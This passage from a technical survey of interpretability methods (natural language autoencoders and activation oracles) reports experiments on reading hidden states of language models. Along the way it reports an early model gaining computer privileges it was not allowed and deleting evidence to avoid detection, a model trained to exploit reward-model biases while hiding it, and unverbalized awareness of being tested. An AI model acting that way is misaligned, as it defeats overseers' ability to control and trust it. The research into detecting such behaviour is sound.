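A description could match an activation without identifying anything the target model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions and feeding the change back into the target. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended with "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had already planned its rhyme.

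The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added Δ, scaled up or down, to the target's activation at the end of the line. When Δ was scaled up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

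A second experiment makes it less likely that the mouse result came simply from adding a direction that makes a model write about mice. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that the formula penalised even numbers. The resulting change to the activation made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did, even though the edit contained no new number for the model to repeat. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

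In Chalmers's terms, both experiments are evidence for the use condition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take the second as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions, or a tendency to produce certain outputs. Either could respond to the edit in the same way.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

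Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate that Claude recognised a test of destructive coding 16% of the time without mentioning it. Anthropic reports signs of such awareness on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these figures by taking 50 random tokens from each of the target model's responses and having the verbalizer describe their activations. A language model then checked whether any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the target thought it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from employees' coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

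Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction:

- They compared 16 kinds of test with real use. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six tests they tried, the measurement rose or fell accordingly.
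- They rewrote the questions from 11 tests to look more realistic. The measurement fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results support the claim that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they give less support for calling that state a suspicion. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial prompts or the usual format of benchmarks would have passed the same checks.

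The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled, because one positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so they don't estimate how strongly the model believed it was in a test. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness of being tested less often than that awareness appeared openly in the model's responses. The suspicion appeared in only a small part of a long response, and the descriptions did not mention it even for tokens right next to that part.

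### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark has a known answer. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The target then learned to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

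The auditor was another language model, which could question the target and use various tools. Without access to the target's training data, it won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations down into a fixed set of features. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the description of an activation in the reply referred to this as a known bias of reward models. When the auditor could search only the texts from the target's first stage of training, it often found the documents about the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. When it could also search the data from later stages, it mostly searched that later data and did worse, and the NLA raised its win rate.

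The NLA's own training texts never mentioned the study, but its two models started as copies of the target, which had already been trained on text about it. The descriptions may therefore have come partly from what the verbalizer had learned before it became part of the NLA. The result also depended on the choice of layer. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers chose the earlier layer because a previous study had found a relevant feature there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that clue.

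*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different test with a known answer, using the secret-word task. The experimenters applied verbalizers trained on four base models, without further training, to copies of those models that were hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Unlike an activation oracle, a verbalizer receives no question, so its prompt gave no hint of a secret.

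Anthropic also uses NLAs to examine models before releasing them. NLAs helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and the researchers later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. According to Bazzani and Mossing, such use was common by November 2026. They cite two more examples from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained computer privileges it was not supposed to have and then deleted the evidence, and the descriptions presented the deletion as an attempt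 to avoid detection.

### Which claims to believe

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by checking the descriptions' claims about the input text against the text itself. Claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or other details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage did not mention.

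Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods. In one case, Opus 4.6 worked out that the answer to a sum was 491, received 492 from a faulty tool, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had relied on its own earlier calculation. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this.

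The reconstructor provides a weak check on individual claims. On average, deleting true claims from descriptions worsened the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, but this difference was unreliable for any single description. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reward was based on reconstruction and true claims helped more.

False claims related to the text also helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones. For example, a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty might still indicate the dynasty. Such a claim resembles ARC's second counterexample because it conveys information through a false but possible story. However, a reader could guess the association here, so it need not be a private code.

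Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims and made the descriptions considerably more accurate by adding a second reward for the last 50 of 550 rounds of training. A language model checked each description against the text and several possible continuations, rewarding correct claims and penalising wrong ones. When the researchers had tried penalising false claims throughout training, the verbalizer had mostly learned to be vague. Limiting the penalty to the last 50 rounds largely avoided this. However, the reward did not cover claims about the model's inner state, which somebody trying to elicit latent knowledge would most want to check, because the checker could not verify them.

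The same study found that a rising reconstruction score does not guarantee more useful descriptions. Results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at mentioning how the model might have solved a maths problem and at indicating when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

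Even so, the descriptions could bring out knowledge that the model did not use when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations on the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so a better reader could work out what Qwen knew but had failed to report.

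### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will learn the truth from a description. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "safe" and "stolen" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would be exactly the same, but the SmartVault's owner would believe the opposite of what the verbalizer meant. In general, for any reversible change of wording σ:

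(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The left side is an NLA that applies the change when writing and reverses it when reading, and the right side is the original NLA. The argument is similar to Putnam's, except that this swap changes the answers people read. It does not show that training will produce such a code, and a warm start on ordinary English makes a complete swap unlikely. It also does not rule out that, among the NLAs people actually train, higher-scoring ones tend to be more informative.

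Denamganaï therefore measured how much readers could learn from the descriptions, using the NLAs for Qwen and Gemma and just under 100 real chatbot conversations for each. A language model wrote a short, true account of some aspect of each conversation and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two false claims. Another language model read the NLA's description of an activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

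A reader might sometimes succeed without help, because the true account can differ from the others in style. To correct for this, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from the wrong conversation and used the result as a baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With Qwen's descriptions, the reader scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, a gain of (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 12%. The gain was about 25% with Gemma's descriptions, and between 92% and 100% when the reader saw the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account referred to. One would expect this from the training, which rewards a description for leading back to the right activation and doesn't require it to rule out a similar but false account.

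Anybody who had read the conversation could have passed that test, so a poor result does not prove that NLAs fail to reveal hidden knowledge. A second test was about something the conversation did not show, which was whether a hint had changed the model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The experimenter could tell which by asking the same question without the hint, but the reader could not see that answer.

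A linear probe on the activations could distinguish the two cases for both models, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. For Qwen, the descriptions' gain was at most 8%, even on questions where knowing the correct answer could have helped a reader. The activations therefore contained information about why the model had answered as it did, but the NLA's descriptions omitted it.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor changes to the NLA improved the result. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that explanation, although that work used different models and hints.

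To use descriptions without trusting the score, Šekrst and Geld propose listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and treating the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them. As in the rabbit test, a researcher would edit a single claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the claim. If it does, the researcher would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activations and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

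The hypothesis that a model is planning a rhyme leads to an obvious prediction, but it is harder to find one that distinguishes a suspicion of being tested from a reaction to artificial-looking prompts. Šekrst and Geld object that Anthropic's advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is least practical in such cases, including hidden goals and deliberate deception, which are the main reasons for wanting the tool.

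## Scoring candidate answers and attaching a confidence

A translator assigns probabilities to many possible answers, but the answer it writes doesn't show how probable the others were. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to act only on answers that are probably right. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of attaching a confidence between 0 and 1 to an activation oracle's answers in the secret-word task, where the answer is always one of the same 20 words.

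### Five ways to get a confidence

One option is the probability of the answer as written. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the question, the inserted activations and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.54, the product of the two. Torrielli and colleagues expected confidences calculated this way to be generally too low, because the same answer can be written in other ways, and each of these has some of the probability.

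Agreement between repeated answers avoids that problem. The researchers asked the oracle the same question 20 times and took the most common answer:

confidence = number of samples that give the most common answer / 20

The samples differ because the oracle picks its tokens partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is.

The researchers also asked the oracle directly, adding "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" after its answer and dividing the number it wrote by 100. In one example, the target was hiding the word "blue", and the oracle guessed it on one attempt but not on another. The oracle wrote 100 both times, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

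In label scoring, the researchers also ask about confidence, but allow only five replies, from "very low" to "very high". They calculate the probability of each label instead of having the oracle write one. The confidence can be the probability of "very high", or a probability-weighted average in which the labels count as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If "very high" has a probability of 0.6, "high" 0.3 and "medium" 0.1, the average is 0.54 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.80.

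Forced choice requires a list of possible answers. The researchers calculate the probability of each candidate and divide it by the total for the list:

confidence(a) = P(a) / [P(a₁) + P(a₂) + … + P(a₂₀)]

The candidate with the highest confidence becomes the answer.

### Surface form competition

Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.50, "blue" 0.18 and "moon" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.30 over other strings. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret", which only repeats a word from the question and doesn't show that the oracle gives "blue" nine times the probability of "moon". If the auditor knows that the hidden word is either "blue" or "moon", she can ignore the other strings and calculate the confidence in "blue" as 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.90.

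Torrielli and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to surface form competition, a term from Holtzman, West and colleagues' *Surface Form Competition* (2021). A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so every string it might write takes probability from the others. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub". The probability of "bathtub" doesn't count towards the right option, so a wrong option such as "puddle" can score higher. Generic replies such as "I don't know" can also take much of the probability, as "secret" does in the oracle's answers.

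Forced choice removes the generic replies but does not add up different wordings of the same answer. If an oracle divides its probability between "ship", "boat" and "vessel", only "ship" counts. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this cannot change the result. Let a₁ be the most likely candidate and a₂ the runner-up. The ranking is safe if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between them:

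1 − [P(a₁) + P(a₂) + …] < P(a₁) − P(a₂)

If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, 0.10 lies outside the list. Even if synonyms of "puddle" held all of it, the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still score higher. In the example with "blue" and "moon", 0.80 lies outside the list, which is more than the gap of 0.16, so the condition fails. The 0.90 is then reliable only if other words for "moon" hold little of the remaining probability.

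Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt, so that an option doesn't lose merely because it is a rare phrase. On one set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. An auditor might similarly divide each word's probability by its probability when the oracle receives no activations. But Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Holtzman's method generally lowered accuracy for models that did better when the prompt listed the options. Listing the options put much more of the probability on them but made some models less accurate.

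### Accuracy, calibration error and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. To judge the confidence scores as well, Torrielli and colleagues used two further measures.

The expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The researchers sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each group they find the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy, and then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

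calibration error = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.3 and gets 12 right. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.30, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the size of the scores. An oracle that gave every right answer a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01 would have a perfect AUROC but a large calibration error if it was often right. Conversely, an oracle that is right 41% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.41 has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

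### Results on four oracles

The experiment used oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. For each one, the researchers combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target and three wordings of the question, which gave 6,000 samples per method. The ranges below cover all four oracles:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
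| Agreement over 20 samples, temperature 1 | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label scoring, probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Forced choice had the highest accuracy and AUROC on every oracle. The more confident half of its answers was right at least 90% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors forced choice, because the list of candidates gives the oracle information it lacks when it writes freely. But the list alone would give only 5% accuracy, so most of the performance must come from the activations.

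At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 candidate words. The oracle instead wrote things like "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all. On these samples, forced choice picked the secret word 32% to 48% of the time. In other samples, where the word was missing from all 20 repeated answers, forced choice still found it 23% to 30% of the time.

An oracle can therefore extract information that it almost never writes down. This might also have happened in the arithmetic test where an oracle kept answering 10 or 12. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* acknowledges that the right number could have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but the researchers did not check this rigorously.

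The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were almost useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 nearly every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to express high confidence whether or not they are right. Label scoring partly avoids this problem. "Very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample, but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was right. Label scoring worked well on the two largest oracles and was the best calibrated of all the methods there, but it worked badly on Qwen3-8B.

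The results behind these averages varied widely between words. When the researchers used agreement on Gemma-2-9B, the oracle found "jump" 63% of the time but never found "song" or "wave". All four oracles used the same training recipe, so the ranking of the methods might not hold for translators trained in other ways.

### Keeping only the answers that agree

Bauer and colleagues used agreement to decide which answers to keep. On their version of the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time when given the activation for a single token. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. They kept results for 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those were right.

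Out of 1,000 questions, this filter would keep 194 answers, of which about 183 would be right. Without it, the oracle would get 466 right, so the filter discards most of the correct answers. That may be acceptable to an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but not if a missed answer means approving a dangerous model. A discarded answer should not count as evidence that the target is hiding nothing.

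Agreement depends on the temperature, so 80% agreement doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. At a low temperature, the oracle repeats its most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, Torrielli and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75. The best temperature for Qwen3-8B was 1.0. Torrielli and colleagues recommend 1.0 for anyone who has no labelled examples, and Bauer and colleagues also sampled at that temperature.

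### What the questioner must already know

To use the probability of the written answer, the person asking needs access to the oracle's probabilities, but the oracle has to answer only once. Measuring agreement requires only the answers, but she needs many of them and a way to tell which ones mean the same thing. The experiment made this easy by reducing each answer to the first of the 20 candidate words that appeared in it, or to its first word if none did. For an open question, such as what a model is trying to achieve, someone would have to decide whether two different sentences express the same goal.

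Labelled examples help with calibration. If an auditor already knows five of the secret words, she can use them to choose a temperature at which average agreement roughly matches accuracy. She can also fit a formula that rescales the scores. On Qwen3-8B, one such formula reduced the calibration error of the written numbers from 0.58 to 0.01 when the researchers fitted it on half of the samples and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error was still 0.22, so known secrets may be a poor guide to unknown ones. The formula also couldn't make the numbers better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

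Forced choice requires candidate answers, which some questions already contain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment" and comparing the oracle's scores for the two words. Because an oracle may give a higher score to whichever option comes last, the researchers asked the question in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose "evaluation" scores 2 points higher than "deployment" when it comes last and 1 point lower when it comes first. Its average lead is 0.5 points, which is much weaker evidence for "evaluation" than the 2-point lead alone would suggest.

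Even the answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on the wording. Bauer and colleagues report that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" could easily change an oracle's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The AUROC was fairly stable, because the new wording mostly shifted all the scores towards "yes" or "no" and left their order much the same.

A list of candidates can also mislead by omitting the true answer. If the hidden word in the earlier example were "gold", a forced choice between "blue" and "moon" would still give "blue" 90% confidence. Similarly, neither "evaluation" nor "deployment" is correct for a model that has no view on the matter. An auditor could add "neither" as an option, but its probability would again depend on how readily the oracle writes that word.

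The hardest questions are those for which nobody can list the possible answers and nobody has labelled examples. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective faces such a question. So does the SmartVault's owner if she asks how a plan works and the answer involves a property of transistors that no human knows. She can't use forced choice or check the calibration. Torrielli and colleagues suggest ranking the free-text answers by confidence and investigating the most confident ones first. Agreement and the probability of the written answer can each be used for the ranking, and both have an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every oracle. But this assumes that she can investigate the answers, and in ARC's problem she often can't.

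### Agreement with labels, confidence and fidelity

A translator's "score" can mean its accuracy, confidence or fidelity. Accuracy is how often its answers match the labels, which people usually supply. Confidence is the translator's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Fidelity is how well the answer reflects what the predictor represents, and eliciting latent knowledge depends on fidelity.

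In the secret-word task, the label is a word that the target knows and that the oracle can get only from the target's activations. High confidence in the right word is therefore good evidence that the oracle has read it from those activations.

When the fake feed in the SmartVault example fools a person, a human simulator reports with 99.9% confidence that the diamond is there, and the person who labels the example agrees. If the simulator forecasts people this well on other questions too, its accuracy and calibration will both look excellent, because the labels record what people believe. But its answer is unfaithful, since the predictor represents a theft. A direct translator would report a 95% chance that the diamond is gone, which would be scored as a confident mistake against the labels.

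An answer can also be true but unfaithful. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a translator on facts about invented people that its target had not been trained on. They gave it the target's activations for text containing those people's names. The target did not have these facts, so a faithful translator should have scored 0. The translator named the right favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but an ordinary benchmark would have counted them all as correct.

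Better calibration would not solve this problem. A translator that has learned the facts about an invented person can assign justifiably high confidence to its answers while using only the name from the target. Reconstruction scores don't measure fidelity either, since a false claim can help rebuild an activation.

A more direct test is to change the predictor, as in the rabbit experiment. Šekrst and Geld describe another case, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it probably did use the feature in this way. The same method could be used to test a translator's claim that the model is thinking of Texas. However, finding the features for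 even one prompt took a lot of human work, and the features came from a second model trained to imitate the original.

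## Answers that come from the translator's own knowledge

Suppose a target model processes a text about Italy, and a translator that receives its activations says the country's currency is the euro. The target may have inferred the currency, with the translator decoding that inference from the activations. The text may instead have mentioned euros, so that the translator only had to recover a word from the input. Or the activations may have preserved "Italy" and nothing about money, and the translator supplied the euro from its own training. The answer is right in all three cases, but it reveals the target's knowledge only in the first.

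A right answer can therefore come from the translator's parametric knowledge, which it stored in its weights during training, as well as from text inversion. Li and colleagues ask whether translators provide anything that doesn't come from these two sources. They call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not through ordinary access, such as prompting.

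Privileged information can show up only on certain questions. Let Y be the fact in question, x the transcript the target has read, h its activation and z the translator's description. Denamganaï proves that if the transcript settles Y, then

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

where I(Y; z) is the amount of information that z gives about Y. The target computes h from x, and the translator computes z from h. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any. On such questions, an ideal reader of the transcript would do at least as well as any translator. A translator can offer something new only on questions that the transcript leaves open, such as what the target learned in training or why it chose an answer.

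### How this differs from simulating a human

A human simulator answers with what a person would believe, but a translator that relies on its own knowledge answers with what it has learned, which may be more than any person knows. Suppose a plan defeats the SmartVault by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows. A human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. A translator that had learned about this property in its own training could recover the actions from the predictor's activations, recognise the attack and report that the diamond is gone. It would give this answer even if the predictor had missed the attack.

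The two failures therefore need different tests. A question that no person can answer will expose a human simulator, but a translator with enough knowledge of its own may still answer it correctly. Better labels don't help either, because if the correct label is "the euro", training rewards the translator equally for reading the currency from the activations and for supplying it from its own knowledge. Researchers need cases where the target's knowledge differs from the translator's to tell these apart.

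### Facts that text alone can answer

Li and colleagues first checked whether an existing benchmark contained such cases. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts activations into an untrained copy of the target, and a translator trained on the LatentQA questions. The benchmark asks for simple facts about something in the target's input. For comparison, the researchers gave the same text and question to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. An answer was correct if the right words appeared in its first 20 tokens. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

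| Fact | Trained translator | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

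On a second model, Ministral-8B, the text-only copy did better than the trained translator, with an average of 0.68 against 0.61.

Although the averages for Llama are equal, the trained translator did significantly better on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Its advantage on athletes might come from privileged information, but it might also come from brevity. Training on LatentQA teaches a model to answer concisely, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

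A translator that read every currency from the activations could score about 0.8, and so could one that recovered the country's name and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Because the benchmark can't distinguish the two, these results don't show that the translator ignored the target's knowledge.

The second explanation requires the activations to preserve the input text, so Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from them. They trained it on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset, then applied it to the benchmark's texts. The model reconstructed these almost word for word when it received the activations for every token. With only one activation, it usually kept the structure of the sentence but changed the details. For example, a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

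The researchers then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary chat model that had no access to the activations. The chat model's accuracy also averaged 0.64 when the texts were reconstructed from the full set of activations. A translator could therefore have reached its score by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment doesn't show that it did.

### Invented people

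Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictional people, to separate the two models' knowledge. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers trained the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, but did not show these to the translator. They then gave the target the sentence "My name is [name]", using one of the names, and asked the translator about that person.

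There were three versions of the dataset. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes between people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is made up. One character, Thexyx Wyryx, lives in Lumina and likes to eat Braiseroast. The trained translator's accuracy on Llama was:

| Version | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
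|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible attributes | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Made-up attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On Ministral, accuracy for the country fell from 1.00 to 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and to 0.00 when they used made-up ones.

The targets had learned at least some of what the translator failed to report. The target for the made-up version correctly completed sentences such as "Thexyx Wyryx is from" 86% of the time for countries and between 50% and 92% of the time for the other attributes. The original model got none right. Since the target gives these facts when prompted, they aren't privileged in the strict sense. But they don't appear in the text the activations came from, so reconstructing that text would not provide them.

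On the shuffled version, the translator named the country from the plausible version 94% of the time, although the target had learned a different one. For Mohammad Aziz, it would have answered "Pakistan" while reading a target trained on "France".

Li and colleagues conclude that the translator relied on its own associations with the names. But the target had also learned such associations before the researchers taught it the shuffled facts. If some survived, the translator may have read "Pakistan" from the target's activations. The experiment cannot rule this out because both models started from the same pretrained family. In either case, someone who trusted the translator would have been wrong about what the target had most recently learned.

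A variant with Patchscopes changed which models had learned the shuffled facts. When the reading model had not learned them, accuracy was 1% to 3%, and teaching them to the target made no measurable difference. When both models had learned them, accuracy rose to between 19% and 35%, depending on the layer.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. In one example, the input concerned a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the researchers asked for the currency while insisting that it "must be" the shekel. The trained translator answered that it was the shekel. When they suggested the forint but said they weren't sure, it answered that it was the New Zealand dollar. If an auditor states her suspicion in the question, the translator may therefore repeat it, and she could mistake the answer for a finding.

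### Chance and missing facts

A translator can fail on PersonaQA because it doesn't read the target's knowledge, or because the activations it receives don't contain that knowledge. In a follow-up experiment that bears on this, Li and colleagues invented 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and taught the target about all 200. They taught the translator about only 160 of these people before training it on LatentQA, then tested it on the other 40. They also trained linear probes on the target's activations for the 160 people.

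The second row of this table covers the experiment mentioned earlier, in which only the translator had learned about the invented people. The accuracies are averages over the six attributes:

| What the target had learned | Trained translator | Patchscopes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts about all 200 people | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| None of the facts | 0.27 | 0.37 | Not tested |

For single attributes, the two translation methods scored between 0.12 and 0.50 when the target had no relevant knowledge. None of the correct answers could have come from the target, but the translator could have guessed some of them because it had learned which foods and sports exist in the invented world.

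If an attribute has ten equally common values, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10. If a quarter of the people share one value, always guessing that value gives 0.25, which is about what the trained translator and the probe scored. Because the test set has only 40 people, someone with a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly would still score 0.20 or more about 4% of the time. The translator's 0.12 for countries is therefore very weak evidence of knowledge, but its 0.45 for food is hard to explain by guessing unless one food was very common.

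Chance is an even bigger problem for Patchscopes. The method inserts an activation into each layer of the reading model in turn, and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any of the resulting answers was right. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so if each answer were an independent guess with a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer would be 1 − 0.9³² = 97%. The benefit of repeated guesses is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers give similar answers. To measure it, the researchers asked an ordinary model each question about the shuffled people 32 times, without activations. It scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

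The probe may have scored low because the activations didn't contain the facts. In the follow-up, the target gave the right country only 20% of the time when prompted to complete a sentence, so there was little for a translator to read. For the other attributes, it was right between 78% and 97% of the time. Those facts may still have been missing from the activations, which came from the words "My name is" and a name, because a model may not retrieve someone's favourite board game until the text calls for it.

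The probes were not a strong test of this either. Each had to learn up to ten categories from 160 people, or about 16 examples per category. Its only input was the last token's activation from one layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers. A probe with more data might have found facts that these missed. The low scores on shuffled and made-up attributes are therefore good evidence that the translator failed to report the target's knowledge, but weaker evidence that this knowledge was available to the translator and it used its own instead.

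Activation oracles, which train on a much wider range of questions, do somewhat better. The original PersonaQA data were not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built a shuffled version. The scores reported earlier, about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, come from that version. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people. If that was typical, each attribute had roughly 20 to 33 values, and guessing would give 3% to 5%, about what the untrained models scored. The oracles had trained only on the original models' activations, so they could not have memorised the new facts, and their accuracy above chance most likely came from the fine-tuned targets. This is evidence against the idea that a translator must already share the target's knowledge, although the open-model oracles still missed most of the facts.

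### Baselines without activations

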